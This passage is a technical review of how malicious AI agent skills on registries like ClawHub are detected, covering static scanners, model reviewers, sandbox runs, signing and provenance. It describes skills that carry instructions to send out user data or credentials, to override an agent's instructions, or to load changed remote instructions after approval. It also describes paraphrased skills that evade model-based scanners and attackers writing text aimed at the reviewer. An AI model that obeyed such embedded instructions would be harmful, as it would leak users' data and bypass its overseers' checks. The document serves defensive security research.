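On ClawHub, SCS flagged 3.7% of skills, a much smaller share than its false-positive rate in the test would suggest. The benign test skills were therefore probably unusual, perhaps because many were among the most installed. Two accounts published 552 of the 627 skills the researchers confirmed as malicious. The scan shows that SCS can narrow a whole registry to a list people can review, but it is weaker evidence about attacks unlike those in known campaigns.

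### Honest skills that look dangerous

A model, like a pattern rule, can wrongly flag benign skills that install software or handle passwords. Locate-and-Judge's confirmed false alarms included skills that warned users about malware and test files that contained fake keys for a secret scanner. SkillScreen flagged 17% to 30% of 455 benign skills about security tools at its ordinary cut-off. GPT-5.5 flagged only 1.1% of them, so a capable model can often recognise legitimate security work.

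Using GPT-5.5 to recheck SkillScreen's flags would remove many false alarms but also discard attacks that GPT-5.5 fails to recognise. The combination caught only 42.7% of malicious skills from new sources.

Checking each finding against its evidence worked better, reducing the false-positive rate from 33.5% to 4.6% in tests by Gandhi and colleagues while recall stayed at 96.0%. They also scanned 1,587 skills from popular GitHub repositories, and three analysts confirmed 53 of the 59 findings. Those findings were mostly accidental vulnerabilities, so this result is only weak evidence of how well the scanner identifies malicious intent.

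People can review the remaining flags, but they don't always agree. The two reviewers of the Locate-and-Judge results left a third of the 359 skills undecided. A registry needs a rule for these cases, such as keeping the skill out of search until its author explains the suspicious action.

### Different models, different verdicts

A scanner's results can vary widely with the model it uses. *From Instructions to Exploits* reports that AI-Infra-Guard caught 94.0% of malicious skills with GPT-5.4 but only 61.5% with GPT-OSS-120B. Of 20 popular skills, SkillProbe gave conditional verdicts to one with GPT-5.2-Codex and to nine with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Guo, Chen and colleagues treat the models' agreement on most skills as a sign of robustness, but models can agree on a wrong verdict.

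Fixed rules reduce the variation but don't remove it. Across the five models, SCS's recall stayed between 89.7% and 98.3%, but the number of benign skills it flagged ranged from 14 to 34 out of 117. A registry should therefore repeat a labelled test whenever it changes its scanner's model, even if nothing else changes.

### Text the reviewer never reads

SkillScreen reads at most 8,192 tokens, which was enough for all but 17 of the 1,947 skills in its main test. Evidence outside SKILL.md is a bigger problem than long SKILL.md files. In a test on 200 malicious skills, SkillScreen's recall at its high-recall cut-off fell from 99.8% to 87.0% when the evidence was no longer in SKILL.md.

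One solution is to read more of the package. A version of SkillScreen that accepts about 32,000 tokens and includes supporting files caught 99.0% of malicious packages and flagged 0.33% of benign ones. However, the training and test packages came from the same collection, so these results don't test SkillScreen's main weakness, which is packages from unfamiliar sources.

Gandhi and colleagues' scanner skips any document that exceeds its limit, marks the review as incomplete and names the skipped document. This helps only if the registry withholds approval when a review is incomplete.

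### A reviewer that reads the attacker's words

An attacker may write instructions aimed at the reviewer or describe a harmful action as a routine part of the task. Many defences against prompt injection separate trusted instructions from untrusted data. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* argues that these defences do not work for an agent using a skill, because the agent is supposed to follow the skill's instructions. A reviewer does not need to follow them, so a scanner can treat the entire skill as data.

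Gandhi and colleagues do this by telling the model not to follow the text, withholding tools and requiring exact quotations. The improvement from their validation step does not measure how much this separation contributes. SCS limits the model's influence by using fixed rules for most security decisions after the model translates the text. An attacker could still cause harm by getting the model to mistranslate an instruction.

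Separation also cannot stop a false explanation from leading the reviewer to a wrong verdict. Saha and colleagues found that reworded malicious skills avoided a blocking verdict from a replica of a ClawHub-style scanner in 36.5% to 100% of cases, depending on the strategy. SkillScreen did better in a simpler test, where paraphrasing 200 malicious skills barely changed its recall. Those paraphrases were fixed in advance, but a real attacker can revise a skill after seeing a scanner's verdict.

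## Running the skill in a sandbox

A sandbox run lets testers judge a skill by the agent's recorded actions as well as its text. A false explanation in the skill can persuade a reviewer, but it does not change what the agent sends over the network.

### One run, step by step

The malicious version of csv-summary has the agent send the user's table to an outside address. Testing this skill with the procedure in *From Instructions to Exploits* would take five steps.

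1. The testers set up a short-lived machine with made-up files and credentials that don't work anywhere. Each sensitive item contains a canary, a unique value they will recognise if it turns up elsewhere.
2. They install the skill in the normal way, so that an agent loads it and reads SKILL.md. Running only the bundled scripts would miss a harmful step written in prose.
3. They give the agent an ordinary request, such as an overview of sales.csv, without mentioning security.
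4. Software records the agent's tool calls, the programs it starts, the files it opens and its network traffic.
5. Fixed rules compare this record with the suspicion that prompted the test.

For the malicious csv-summary, the record might look like this:

```
agent     read SKILL.md
agent     ran scripts/summary.py on sales.csv
file      opened sales.csv
agent     sent a web request to stats.example
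network   request contained the canary from sales.csv
```

The last line proves that the user's data left the machine, so the suspicion would count as confirmed under the rules. It counts as refuted only if the agent reached the suspicious step under complete monitoring and no harm followed. If the agent refused, ran out of time or never reached that step, the result is inconclusive, so an uneventful run doesn't count as proof that a skill is safe.

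### What the record adds to the text

A sandbox run captures the commands the agent composes from prose instructions and any programs the skill downloads, neither of which a reviewer sees in the skill's folder.

Running a skill can also test the claims in its documentation. *SkillSentry* describes oura-briefing, a skill whose documentation said it would delete temporary files only after the user agreed. OpenClaw's Skill Vetter relied on that statement and rated the skill normal with 95% confidence. SkillSentry ran the skill among decoy files, and its cleanup script deleted some of them without asking. The files survived when the skill was switched off, so the skill caused the deletion, not the agent's usual behaviour. A second run gave the same result. A careful reader could also have noticed that the script never asked for confirmation, but the run gave direct evidence of the deletion.

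Undisclosed behaviour of this kind is common among malicious skills. Liu, Chen and colleagues confirmed 157 skills as malicious and compared each skill's documentation with its behaviour. In 115 of them (73%), they found at least one capability that a user could not have inferred from the documentation, most often a connection to an undisclosed server.

A record still needs interpretation. It would show the PowerPoint skill's upload, but not who controlled the server.

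### From 98,380 skills to 157

Liu, Chen and colleagues collected 98,380 skills from skills.rest and SkillsMP in January 2026. They used regular expressions to search the text and scripts for 14 suspicious patterns, and GPT-5.2 to look for manipulative instructions in SKILL.md. These two checks left 4,287 candidates.

The team put each candidate skill in an isolated container with fake API and SSH keys and a 60-second time limit. They ran it three to five times with different inputs, some of which GPT-5.2 wrote. A skill went on to manual review if it sent out a fake key, made unexplained network connections, unpacked hidden code or unexpectedly requested administrator rights. Two researchers then studied the logs and code of all 762 skills sent to review. They confirmed a skill as malicious only if both thought it was at least probably malicious.

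| Stage | Skills remaining | Share later confirmed as malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Collected | 98,380 | 0.16% |
| Matched a static check | 4,287 | 3.7% |
| Showed a warning sign when run | 762 | 20.6% |
| Confirmed by both reviewers | 157 | |

Most of the 605 skills rejected at the last stage were legitimate tools, such as password managers and penetration-testing utilities. A warning sign from a run was therefore right about one time in five, too rarely to justify blocking skills automatically.

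The team reports 99.6% precision for its method, compared with at most 1.1% for Cisco's Skill Scanner, and calls this a 90-fold improvement. The two figures are not comparable. The 99.6% comes from a test on 150 malicious skills, sampled from the team's own confirmed cases, and 150 benign skills, drawn from those that had already passed its static checks. The 1.1% applies to the whole collection, where malicious skills were rare.

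A fairer comparison would use the whole collection for both, which gives 20.6% after the sandbox stage and at most 1.1% for Skill Scanner. The improvement is still large, but this comparison favours the team's method because any attack that only Skill Scanner caught counts as a false alarm.

The 157 labels are also less certain than the 99.6% figure suggests. Both registries eventually removed all the reported skills, which the team treats as independent confirmation, but a registry may remove a reported skill simply to be safe. Yang and colleagues later upheld only 95 labels in what appears to be the same collection.

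### Adding runtime evidence to a model's review

*The Devil Wears Markdown* tests more directly how much running a skill adds. It uses 400 malicious and 300 benign skills from public collections, with 560 for developing its system and the other 140 (80 malicious and 60 benign) for testing it.

The system has three parts. Pattern rules search the files, an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 runs the skill in a container for up to five minutes, and a group of Qwen models assesses the evidence and gives a verdict. The Claude agent is instructed to treat the skill as untrusted, carry out only safe steps, and record any unsafe instruction it skips.

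The system turns the sandbox record into a score out of 100. Each suspicious pattern starts with 40, 70 or 100 points, depending on its severity. The system then multiplies these points by a factor for the quality of the evidence. The factor is 1.00 for an action that the monitors observed and 0.85 for a dangerous instruction that the agent found in the skill but did not follow. It is only 0.45 for a remark by the agent that the system cannot trace to the skill. If *e* is the highest result, *R* the sum of the others and *B* a bonus of up to 15 points for independent evidence, then

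score = min(100, *e* + 0.1*R* + *B*).

Suppose the agent skips an instruction to upload private files, worth 100 points, and the monitors record a minor oddity worth 40. The skipped instruction contributes 85 points and the oddity 4, so the score before any bonus is 89, above the threshold of 35 for malicious behaviour. The researchers did not test how sensitive their results are to these numbers.

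They summarise accuracy with the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

F1 is 1 for a perfect scanner and falls sharply if either precision or recall is low. The researchers ran other scanners on the same 140 skills.

| Scanner | Malicious skills caught (of 80) | Benign skills flagged (of 60) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's OSS-Detect-Backdoor | 26 | 17 | 0.42 |
| YARA rules | 73 | 49 | 0.72 |
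| Cisco, default | 73 | 33 | 0.79 |
| Cisco, with a model | 68 | 40 | 0.72 |
| Full system | 68 | 5 | 0.89 |

The number of alerts was a poor indicator of whether a skill was malicious. The YARA rules raised an average of 106 alerts per benign skill and 60 per malicious one. Cisco's default mode flagged a skill on a single alert, which probably helps explain why its recall was so much higher here than on MalSkillBench.

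Adding a model to Cisco's scanner made it worse on both measures. But that model, Qwen3:8B, was small, while the full system used a Qwen model with 122 billion parameters for its final judgement and also used Claude in the sandbox. The full system did better, but the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from its design and how much from its stronger models.

An ablation, in which researchers remove parts of a system to see what each contributes, gives better evidence. All four versions of the system used the same Qwen models to reach a verdict, but each gave the models different evidence.

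| Evidence given to the models | Malicious skills caught (of 80) | Benign skills flagged (of 60) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill text only | 54 | 21 | 0.70 |
| Text and static findings | 28 | 3 | 0.50 |
| Text and runtime evidence | 63 | 5 | 0.85 |
| All three | 68 | 5 | 0.89 |

Runtime evidence helped the models most by reducing false alarms from 21 to five, and it also helped them catch nine more malicious skills. Static findings alone cut recall by almost half, perhaps because the models treated skills without a serious match as safe. With both runtime evidence and static findings, the models caught five more attacks than with runtime evidence alone, without any new false alarms.

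The ablation has its own weakness, because the runtime evidence included Claude's written output, and Claude had been told to note anything unsafe when it read the skill. Part of the gain may therefore come from having a second, stronger model read the skill, rather than from anything that happened on the machine. Giving the Qwen models Claude's assessment without running the skill would have separated the two effects.

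The sample is also small. With five false alarms among 60 benign skills, the true false-positive rate could plausibly be from about 4% to 18%. The increase from 0.85 to 0.89 depends on five skills. In a registry with 1% malicious skills, the same detection and false-positive rates would give a precision of about 9% instead of 93%.

One false alarm, on a skill named research-lookup, came from the final verdict, not the run. The skill used an ordinary installation command and an API key that its service required. Its runtime score was 27.5, below the threshold, and the system labeled the command harmless in one of its findings. The models still rated the skill malicious, with a score of 92.

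### When the agent refuses

Testers need a rule for what to conclude when an agent notices a harmful step and refuses to carry it out. *From Instructions to Exploits* calls such a run inconclusive, while *The Devil Wears Markdown* gives the skipped instruction less weight than one the agent carries out. Lan and Xiao (2026), in *Runtime Skill Audit*, label the skill malicious and record that the agent blocked the harm.

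An example is report-brief-sync, a skill advertised as a tool for tidying up reports. The agent opened the skill's helper script and found code that would send the agent's login details to a remote server. The agent refused to run the script, so the network record stayed empty.

Labelling the skill malicious was reasonable, but the evidence came from reading the code. A scanner that read the script could have found the same evidence without a sandbox. Refusals also make results depend on the test agent, since a less careful agent might have run the script and produced direct evidence. Reports of sandbox results should therefore count blocked and completed attacks separately.

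### Conditions that a run never meets

Each sandbox run tests a skill on only one request and one machine. Lan and Xiao describe a skill that organises files and sends certain ones elsewhere for "review". It does nothing alarming on an empty test machine, but it might send a file of login details from a real one.

The method tailors the test to each skill. A language model predicts which tools and data the skill will use, then writes a realistic request and prepares matching files, credentials or stored memories. If the skill needs Gmail, a fake mail command records what the agent tries to do. When a run fails for technical reasons, another model repairs the set-up and tries again.

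This method caught 44 of 50 malicious skills and wrongly flagged four of 50 benign ones. The best static scanner in the comparison caught 35 and wrongly flagged six. Without its stored knowledge of common attacks, the method caught 41 and wrongly flagged eight. Some of the malicious skills were generated for testing, so the results may not carry over to real attacks.

Liu, Chen and colleagues' count of 157 malicious skills may be too low, because some skills misbehave only under certain conditions. They reviewed 413 of the 4,130 candidates they had not confirmed and report that 93.2% contained triggers, such as a delay or a particular kind of machine, that their 60-second runs had not set off. If the same share of all 4,130 were malicious, the method would have missed more than 3,800 malicious skills and found only about 4% of the total. That estimate is probably too pessimistic, since legitimate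 programs also contain code that runs only under certain conditions and nobody saw these triggers cause harm. Another 1.9% of the sample were attacks that needed more than one session.

The machine's settings can also affect the outcome. *Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems* (2026) describes a run in which a malicious skill named update failed to complete its main steps. The researchers concluded that all three of its routes would have worked if the agent could get administrator rights without a password, as it can on many automated build machines. A sandbox with tighter settings than users' own machines can therefore make a skill look less dangerous than it is. Some skills may also detect that they are in a sandbox and behave harmlessly there.

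### Harm without a system trace

A sandbox's record of files, programs and network connections shows little about an attack on the agent's goals or answers. Sixteen of the skills that Liu, Chen and colleagues confirmed as malicious overrode the agent's instructions without fetching code from elsewhere. They conclude that monitoring code would not be enough to catch this kind of attack. Another skill, a bridge to Slack, banned the agent from using its tool for asking the user questions, and the record would not show the questions the agent never asked.

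A sandbox can reveal some of these attacks if it records the agent's tool calls in enough detail. For example, a fake mail service could record the extra recipient added by the email skill that copied every message to an outsider.

Bad advice is harder to detect. *The Devil Wears Markdown* cites research on skills that steer a coding agent towards software packages chosen by an attacker. The agent only recommends a package, and any harm comes later, when the user installs it. Testers could compare answers with and without the skill, as SkillSentry compares file changes. But skills are supposed to change an agent's answers, so a person or a model would still have to judge whether the change served the user.

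### The cost of running a whole registry

A sandbox run takes much longer than a text search. *The Devil Wears Markdown* uses a five-minute limit, at which running ClawHub's roughly 85,000 skills one after another would take about 295 days. The final review by the Qwen models averaged 156 seconds per skill, which would add 153 days. A hundred machines could finish both stages in under five days, but the registry would also have to pay for the models. One run per skill would still cover only one set of conditions.

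Liu, Chen and colleagues processed their collection in about 72 hours on a single 64-core server because the only skills they ran in the sandbox were the 4.4% that matched a static check. Attacks that the static checks missed therefore never reached the sandbox.

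## Provenance checks

Provenance checks add evidence that neither a skill's files nor a sandbox run can supply. They answer four separate questions.

| Question | Check | Problem it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Who published the skill? | Publisher verification and ownership of the name or scope | Impersonation |
| Are these the files that someone reviewed? | Hashes and pinned versions | A change after approval |
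| Which repository did they come from? | A source link that the registry has confirmed | A false or outdated link to a trusted project |
| Does anyone accountable vouch for them? | A signature with a skill card, a document stating the skill's purpose, permissions and risks | Tampering, or behaviour the owner did not disclose |

Confirming that a skill came from the repository in its listing doesn't establish that the right person owns that repository. The copied Paperclip skills did come from their listed repository, but the wrong person owned it.

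### Who published the skill

Distributors vary in how they verify publishers. OpenAI's *Submit plugins* requires developers to complete individual or business verification before they publish plugins under their own or a company's name. These plugins may consist only of skills. The directory then displays the verified name. GitHub has a comparable check for organisations that publish apps in its marketplace, but not for skills. According to *Applying for publisher verification for your organization*, GitHub confirms that it can contact the organisation and that the organisation uses two-factor authentication and controls its web domain.

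ClawHub checks that an account is allowed to publish for the owner it names. For plugins, which are packages that extend OpenClaw itself, the first part of the package name must also match that owner, so only the account openclaw can publish @openclaw/dronzer. OpenClaw also bars publishers from labelling their skills with topics such as "official", "trusted" or "verified".

These rules stop people from using a name they don't control, but anyone can still register a similar one. The account getpaperclipai controlled its own name, and *Scope Squatting on ClawHub Exposes AI Supply Chain Risks* (Underhill, 2026) reports the same problem on ClawHub. Once the genuine owner notices the imitation, they can ask ClawHub's staff to step in. OpenClaw's *Org and Namespace Claims* lists the public evidence staff accept, including a project's GitHub history, its domain and its control of the same name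 on npm or PyPI. Staff may then transfer, rename or hide the disputed listing.

Someone who steals a publisher's access token can pass all these checks. ClawHub reduces this risk for plugins through trusted publishing, in which GitHub confirms that a release came from a particular repository and workflow. The owner then doesn't have to keep a long-lived token in the repository for those releases. ClawHub's standard workflow for publishing skills still uses a token.

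### Whether the files have changed

Any change to a file changes its hash, so hashes are a poor way to find new malware but a good way to check that a file is the one someone reviewed.

Pinning a skill means installing one exact version instead of the newest. A user of csv-summary might pin version 1.2.0 and move to 1.3.0 only after someone has reviewed it. But security fixes also have to wait for that review.

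According to OpenClaw's *Skills CLI*, OpenClaw records the hashes of a skill's files when it installs them. If the files no longer match at the next update, OpenClaw refuses to replace them unless the user forces it. This check is meant to protect the user's own edits, but it also reveals changes made by someone else. It runs only when the user updates the skill, so it does not protect sessions between updates.

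The review has to cover the pinned version too. According to OpenClaw's *HTTP API*, ClawHub's moderation status is based on a skill's latest version. A program that looks up an older version must check a separate field to determine whether the status applies to it.

ClawHub stores each release and runs its security checks on those files. With skills.sh, files are more likely to change between review and use because its installer downloads them directly from GitHub, where the owner may have edited them since the last audit. OpenClaw reduces this risk when it installs a skill listed on skills.sh by fetching a particular commit, which is a snapshot of the repository with its own hash. It also tells the user that ClawHub has not scanned the skill.

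### Which repository the files came from

A publisher-supplied link to a well-known repository proves little. ClawHub confirms a skill's source only when its own server found the repository, commit and path during publication or import. Otherwise, it reports the source as unavailable, and OpenClaw's verification command doesn't present the publisher's link as verified.

Even a correct link may stop working or come under someone else's control. In *Context Matters*, Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) found that 21,800 skills in registry indexes were no longer in the repositories the indexes pointed to. They also found that listings for 121 skills on skills.sh and a smaller registry, SkillsDirectory, depended on seven abandoned repositories whose names a stranger could have taken over. The affected skills on skills.sh had a median of 25 downloads, and the most popular had 2,032.

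The researchers reserved the account names so nobody else could take them, and reported the problem to the registries. They recommend that registries distribute the files directly, as ClawHub does. Pinning a commit also helps, because a stranger's replacement files would not match the commit's hash, so the installation would fail.

### Signing and verifying one skill

Suppose a data team wants to publish the harmless csv-summary skill using the method in NVIDIA's *Verify Signed Agent Skills*. The team first scans the folder, resolves the findings and completes a skill card. NVIDIA puts signing after these steps so that the signature covers the reviewed folder.

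The signing program computes a hash for every file and lists the results in a manifest. With invented, shortened hashes, the manifest might look like this:

```
SKILL.md              3f9a...
skill-card.md         c41d...
references/dates.md   b207...
scripts/summary.py    91ce...
```

The program signs the manifest with the team's private key and saves the signature in the folder as skill.oms.sig. If *f*ᵢ is the file at path *p*ᵢ, *H* the hash function and *k* the private key, then

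*M* = {(*p*₁, *H*(*f*₁)), …, (*p*ₙ, *H*(*f*ₙ))} and signature = Sign(*k*, *M*).

A user who installs csv-summary also needs the team's certificate, which contains or leads to the matching public key. The user then runs:

```
model_signing verify certificate csv-summary \
  --signature csv-summary/skill.oms.sig \
  --certificate-chain data-team-cert.pem
```

The program builds a new manifest from the installed files. It accepts the skill only if the new manifest equals *M* and the public key confirms that the private key signed *M*. If someone has added the instruction to send the user's table to an outside address, the hash of SKILL.md no longer matches the one in *M*, so verification fails even though the program doesn't interpret the instruction.

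By default, verification fails if the folder contains a file that was not there at signing. An option makes the program ignore such files, and NVIDIA's documentation advises against using it for production releases unless there is a documented reason. Yet the sample commands in NVIDIA's announcement of verified skills include the option, so users who copy them would get no warning about an added script.

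NVIDIA keeps its certificate in the same GitHub repository as its skills, so an intruder who controlled that repository might replace both. A user who had already saved the certificate or obtained it through another channel would still notice the change.

| Claim about the skill | Does a valid signature prove it? |
|---|---|
| The signed files have not changed | Yes |
| Nobody has added a file | Yes, if verification does not ignore unsigned files |
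| The publisher signed it | Yes, if the certificate is genuine and nobody has stolen the key |
| Someone reviewed it carefully | No, a publisher can sign without a review |
| It is the newest or safest version | No, the signature on an old version can remain valid |
| Outside content it uses has not changed | No, the signature covers only the folder |
| It is harmless | No, an attacker can sign a malicious skill |

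A signature therefore establishes origin and integrity but not intent. It does make the publisher's own claims harder to alter or deny, and the skill card is where those claims belong. NVIDIA's *Write Skill Cards People Can Trust* asks for the skill's owner, intended users, output, version, known risks and the measures that reduce them. A shortened card for csv-summary could read:

```
Description: Summarises a CSV file that the user names.
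Owner: Data Tools team
Risk: The table may contain personal data.
Mitigation: The skill must not send table contents over the network.
Output: Row count and column averages, as text
Version: 1.2.0
```

NVIDIA prefers specific statements like this mitigation to vague warnings that a skill "could make mistakes". Reviewers can test a specific statement. The card doesn't prevent csv-summary from uploading a table, but if a sandbox run shows it doing so, the card is wrong and a named owner is accountable.

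### How a repository changes the reading of an alert

Knowing where a skill came from can also help reviewers dismiss false alarms. A scanner that checks only the request for shell access flags the hypothetical site-deploy skill. If the skill belongs to a web-hosting tool's repository, the surrounding code and documentation may explain the request.

Holzbauer and colleagues tested this idea on 238,180 distinct skills collected in early 2026 from ClawHub, skills.sh, SkillsDirectory and GitHub. Existing scanners disagreed widely about which were dangerous. Five scanners had all checked 27,111 of the skills on skills.sh, and at least one flagged 8,402 of them. Of those, 6,032 had a single alert, and all five scanners flagged only 33.

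To find the most serious alerts, the researchers took skills that Cisco's scanner rated high or critical and that their own GPT-5.3 analysis scored as risky. This gave 8,153 skill-repository pairs. They excluded ClawHub's skills, which had no GitHub repository to examine, and skills at the top level of a repository. From the rest they drew a random sample of 3,000 pairs and managed to copy the repositories for 2,887.

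A language model then compared each skill with excerpts from its repository. It judged whether they dealt with the same subject, whether their code was similar and whether the repository itself looked malicious. The researchers combined this codebase score with a metadata score based on facts such as the repository's age, activity and popularity:

context score = 0.7 × codebase score + 0.3 × metadata score.

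About 72% of the skills matched their repository's subject at least moderately well. Only 15 of the 2,887 skill-repository pairs (0.52%) remained suspicious. In each, the skill matched the repository's code, but the repository looked suspicious and was not a security tool.

*Context Matters* reports in its abstract that "only 0.52% remain suspicious", which is a share of the sampled alerts, not of all 238,180 skills. The final test also depended more on the repository than on the skill, so a malicious skill inside an otherwise ordinary project could have passed. The result is good evidence that few flagged skills came from repositories that looked malicious, but it doesn't establish that the other 99.5% were harmless. The figure also excludes ClawHub, where investigators had found the largest known campaigns.

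Two researchers checked 20 of the flagged repositories by hand. Two of the repositories had disappeared, and both researchers judged the other 18 benign. This supports the view that most alerts were false, but with a sample of 18, up to about 15% of the flagged repositories could still have been malicious.

Repository age and popularity were of limited help in identifying suspicious skills. Repositories with flagged skills had much the same metadata as 1,500 randomly chosen repositories from the same mix of sources. The 15 suspicious pairs averaged 51.5 for the codebase and 41.1 for metadata, which gives an average combined context score of about 48. The researchers treated only scores below 40 as weak, so the combined score would not have singled out a typical suspicious pair.

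A good match can also be misleading. The Paperclip copies would probably have matched their repository very well, and Holzbauer and colleagues acknowledge that a capable attacker could build a convincing one. They recommend using context to prioritise alerts, which is reasonable at about one cent per skill, or a fifth of a cent when the model can reuse earlier processing. A close match could lower an alert's priority, but it should not clear the skill by itself.

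### Instructions that change after approval

The hardest case for provenance checks is a skill that loads instructions from outside its folder. Suppose csv-summary contained an instruction to read its formatting rules from a web page, and someone rewrote the page a month after the team signed the folder. The publisher, version, source repository and every hash would stay the same, and the signature would still be valid.

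*A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security firm AIR demonstrated this gap in June 2026 with a harmless test skill. By AIR's own count, which is unconfirmed, the skill reached about 26,000 agents.

A registry could ban skills that take instructions from outside sources. At the rates in Snyk's February audit, this ban would affect about 2,500 skills on ClawHub today, while a ban on fetching any outside content would affect about 15,000. The narrower ban would disrupt fewer authors but be harder to enforce, because an agent reads data and instructions as the same kind of text. A web page that a skill fetches as data may contain instructions that the agent follows.

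Pinning is less drastic. For example, csv-summary could include the formatting rules in its references folder, where the signature would cover them. If a file is too large to include, the skill can contain its hash, and the software that downloads the file can reject anything that doesn't match. The software must enforce this check, because an agent might ignore a written request to do it.

Authors can also pin the exact versions of the packages a skill installs. In its audit of a skill named ClawHub Publisher, ClawHub warned that the skill's instructions installed outside packages without specifying a version, and that the audit had not covered those packages. It advised users to pin exact versions and review the package code or its lock file, which lists the exact versions of its dependencies. Pinning cannot help a skill whose purpose is to fetch changing information, such as a weather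 forecast.

Registries can also rescan skills every day. A rescan of the stored files may benefit from newer scanner rules or malware reports, but it won't detect a changed web page unless the scanner fetches the page again. If it does, and changes happen at random times, the next scan comes an average of 12 hours after a change. Each scan still records only what the page contained at that moment.

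ClawHub's publishing documentation describes a nightly scan for plugins. For skills, the API documentation describes batch rescans that administrators can start, but no daily schedule.

Limits on the agent's actions can reduce the harm even if nobody notices the change. Once csv-summary includes its own formatting rules, it needs only to read its own files, open one table and run one script. If the agent cannot send data over the network during that task, new instructions cannot make it upload the table. NVIDIA's OpenShell and NemoClaw apply such limits by running agents in sandboxes, controlling their access to files and networks, and enforcing rules on sensitive actions. NVIDIA treats them as a complement to verified skills, which control what enters the agent's workflow.

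Some skills, such as site-deploy, have to run commands and upload files, though the user could restrict uploads to one server. Network limits also don't stop a skill from biasing the agent's advice.

### What distributors require

NVIDIA and OpenClaw both offer a command to "verify" a skill, but they check different things. NVIDIA's compares the installed files with a signature, so the user can confirm they are unchanged without relying on the registry. OpenClaw's retrieves ClawHub's stored decision about a version. It reports success only if the version has a skill card, ClawHub's automated review rated it clean, and moderators haven't blocked it as malware.

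According to *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026), signing was only a proposed step in ClawHub's process at the end of May 2026. ClawHub's current publishing and command-line documentation still does not mention signing. The table compares ClawHub with NVIDIA's catalogue and with skills.sh as Holzbauer and colleagues found it in March.

| Distributor | Publisher | Files | Source | Who vouches |
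|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClawHub | An account with the right to publish for the named owner | Automated checks on the exact release | Confirmed only if ClawHub found the commit itself | ClawHub generates a skill card, with no documented signature |
| NVIDIA's catalogue | An NVIDIA product team | A signature over the whole folder | The product team's repository | The owner completes a skill card for review before signing |
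| skills.sh | No separate login for publishers | Downloaded from GitHub at installation | A GitHub repository | Outside companies provide audits |

ClawHub's skill cards also differ from NVIDIA's in who writes them. OpenClaw says ClawHub verifies the publisher, capabilities, scan results and source itself instead of copying the publisher's description. That makes the card more independent of the publisher, but the card can also repeat a mistake in ClawHub's own review. OpenClaw's *Security Audits* warns that a passing audit is no guarantee and tells users to check the owner, source and version themselves. OpenClaw's *Security* tells users to report vulnerabilities in someone else's skill to the publisher or source repository, not to ClawHub.

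OpenClaw checks ClawHub's verdict before it downloads a skill from an ordinary community publisher, and it refuses malicious or blocked releases. It skips that check for official publishers, so at installation it relies on their identity.

Before publication, NVIDIA's *A Trust Pipeline for Agent Skills* requires a security scan and a test in which agents attempt the same tasks with and without the skill. A skill that doesn't improve the agents' work is not ready for release, even if it passes the scan. The owner then completes the skill card and signs the folder. These rules apply to NVIDIA's own catalogue, where the company knows every publisher, and would be much harder to impose on ClawHub's thousands of outside authors.

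Other distributors leave more of the checking to users. GitHub's command for publishing skills checks names and required fields, then helps the author choose a version tag and create a release, according to Arch Linux's *gh skill publish*. Users can pin the tagged version, but the checks don't establish who the author is or whether the skill is safe. Anthropic's introduction to skills advises users to install skills only from trusted sources and to audit any others before use.

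## How ClawHub combines its checks, and how often they agree

ClawHub runs several kinds of checks on each skill and leaves the verdict to a language model. OpenClaw built this system in stages after the ClawHavoc campaign, and in June 2026 it released the results for nearly every public skill. The scanners rarely flagged the same skills, partly because one flagged about half the registry.

### From user reports to ClawScan

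At the start of February 2026, ClawHub depended on users to report bad skills. Later that month, OpenClaw added scanning by VirusTotal and described the procedure in its announcement.

1. ClawHub packs the skill into a ZIP archive, together with a record of its publisher and versions, and computes the archive's SHA-256 hash.
2. It looks up the hash at VirusTotal and uploads the archive if VirusTotal has not analysed it before.
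3. Code Insight, a VirusTotal feature that uses Google's Gemini model, reads the package and assesses what it does.
4. ClawHub approves the skill if Code Insight rates it benign, adds a warning if the rating is suspicious, and blocks downloads if it is malicious.

Besides matching signatures, ClawHub used Code Insight, a form of model-assisted review. According to VirusTotal (2026), Gemini 3 Flash starts from SKILL.md and also reads the scripts and resources the file refers to. ClawHub needed only one benign rating to approve a skill.

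OpenClaw warned that the new scanning was "not a silver bullet", because a harmful instruction in ordinary language would not match a virus signature and a carefully written prompt injection would not appear in a threat database. It also promised to rescan every active skill daily.

OpenClaw then built its own reviewer, ClawScan. OpenClaw describes the first version as a Codex agent prompted to look for agent risks listed by OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance. OpenClaw says this version caught real attackers but gives no figures. ClawScan was running by 3 March, when it used GPT-5 mini to rate one skill benign with high confidence, according to a review page on ClawHub (2026).

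By May, ClawScan seems to have replaced Code Insight as the main reviewer. According to an unofficial copy of ClawHub's moderation rules from that month, Code Insight could no longer hide a skill on its own, and new uploads waited for ClawScan. Static rules could still block a skill immediately if it matched a malicious signature. ClawHub then hid everything from the skill's publisher until a moderator had reviewed the case. Less serious matches were only evidence for moderators.

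In June OpenClaw announced that it had added SkillSpector, NVIDIA's open-source scanner, which combines fixed checks with analysis by a language model. ClawScan, which by then used GPT-5.5, received the results from SkillSpector, VirusTotal and ClawHub's static rules, along with the skill's metadata, source and moderation history. It then rated the skill clean, suspicious or malicious. SkillSpector could not block a skill by itself. It reported 173 findings for one skill, but ClawScan rated that skill suspicious rather than malicious.

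Unit 42 found five malicious skills on ClawHub between February and May that neither VirusTotal nor ClawScan had blocked. OpenClaw banned the accounts after Unit 42 reported them.

### What each check covers

Koc and colleagues set out what each scanner in the June system examined and what it could miss.

| Check | What it examines | What it looks for | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | Bundled files and the reputation of web addresses | Known malware and suspicious programs | Harmful instructions, excessive permissions and undisclosed behaviour |
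| Static rules | Patterns in text and code | Dangerous commands, exposed keys and untrusted download sources | What the skill is for, and whether it discloses what it does |
| SkillSpector | Instructions, declared capabilities and metadata | Excessive authority, and mismatches between purpose and request | Run-time behaviour, bundled code it has not seen and known malware |

None of the three fully observes what an agent does when it uses the skill, which would take a sandbox run.

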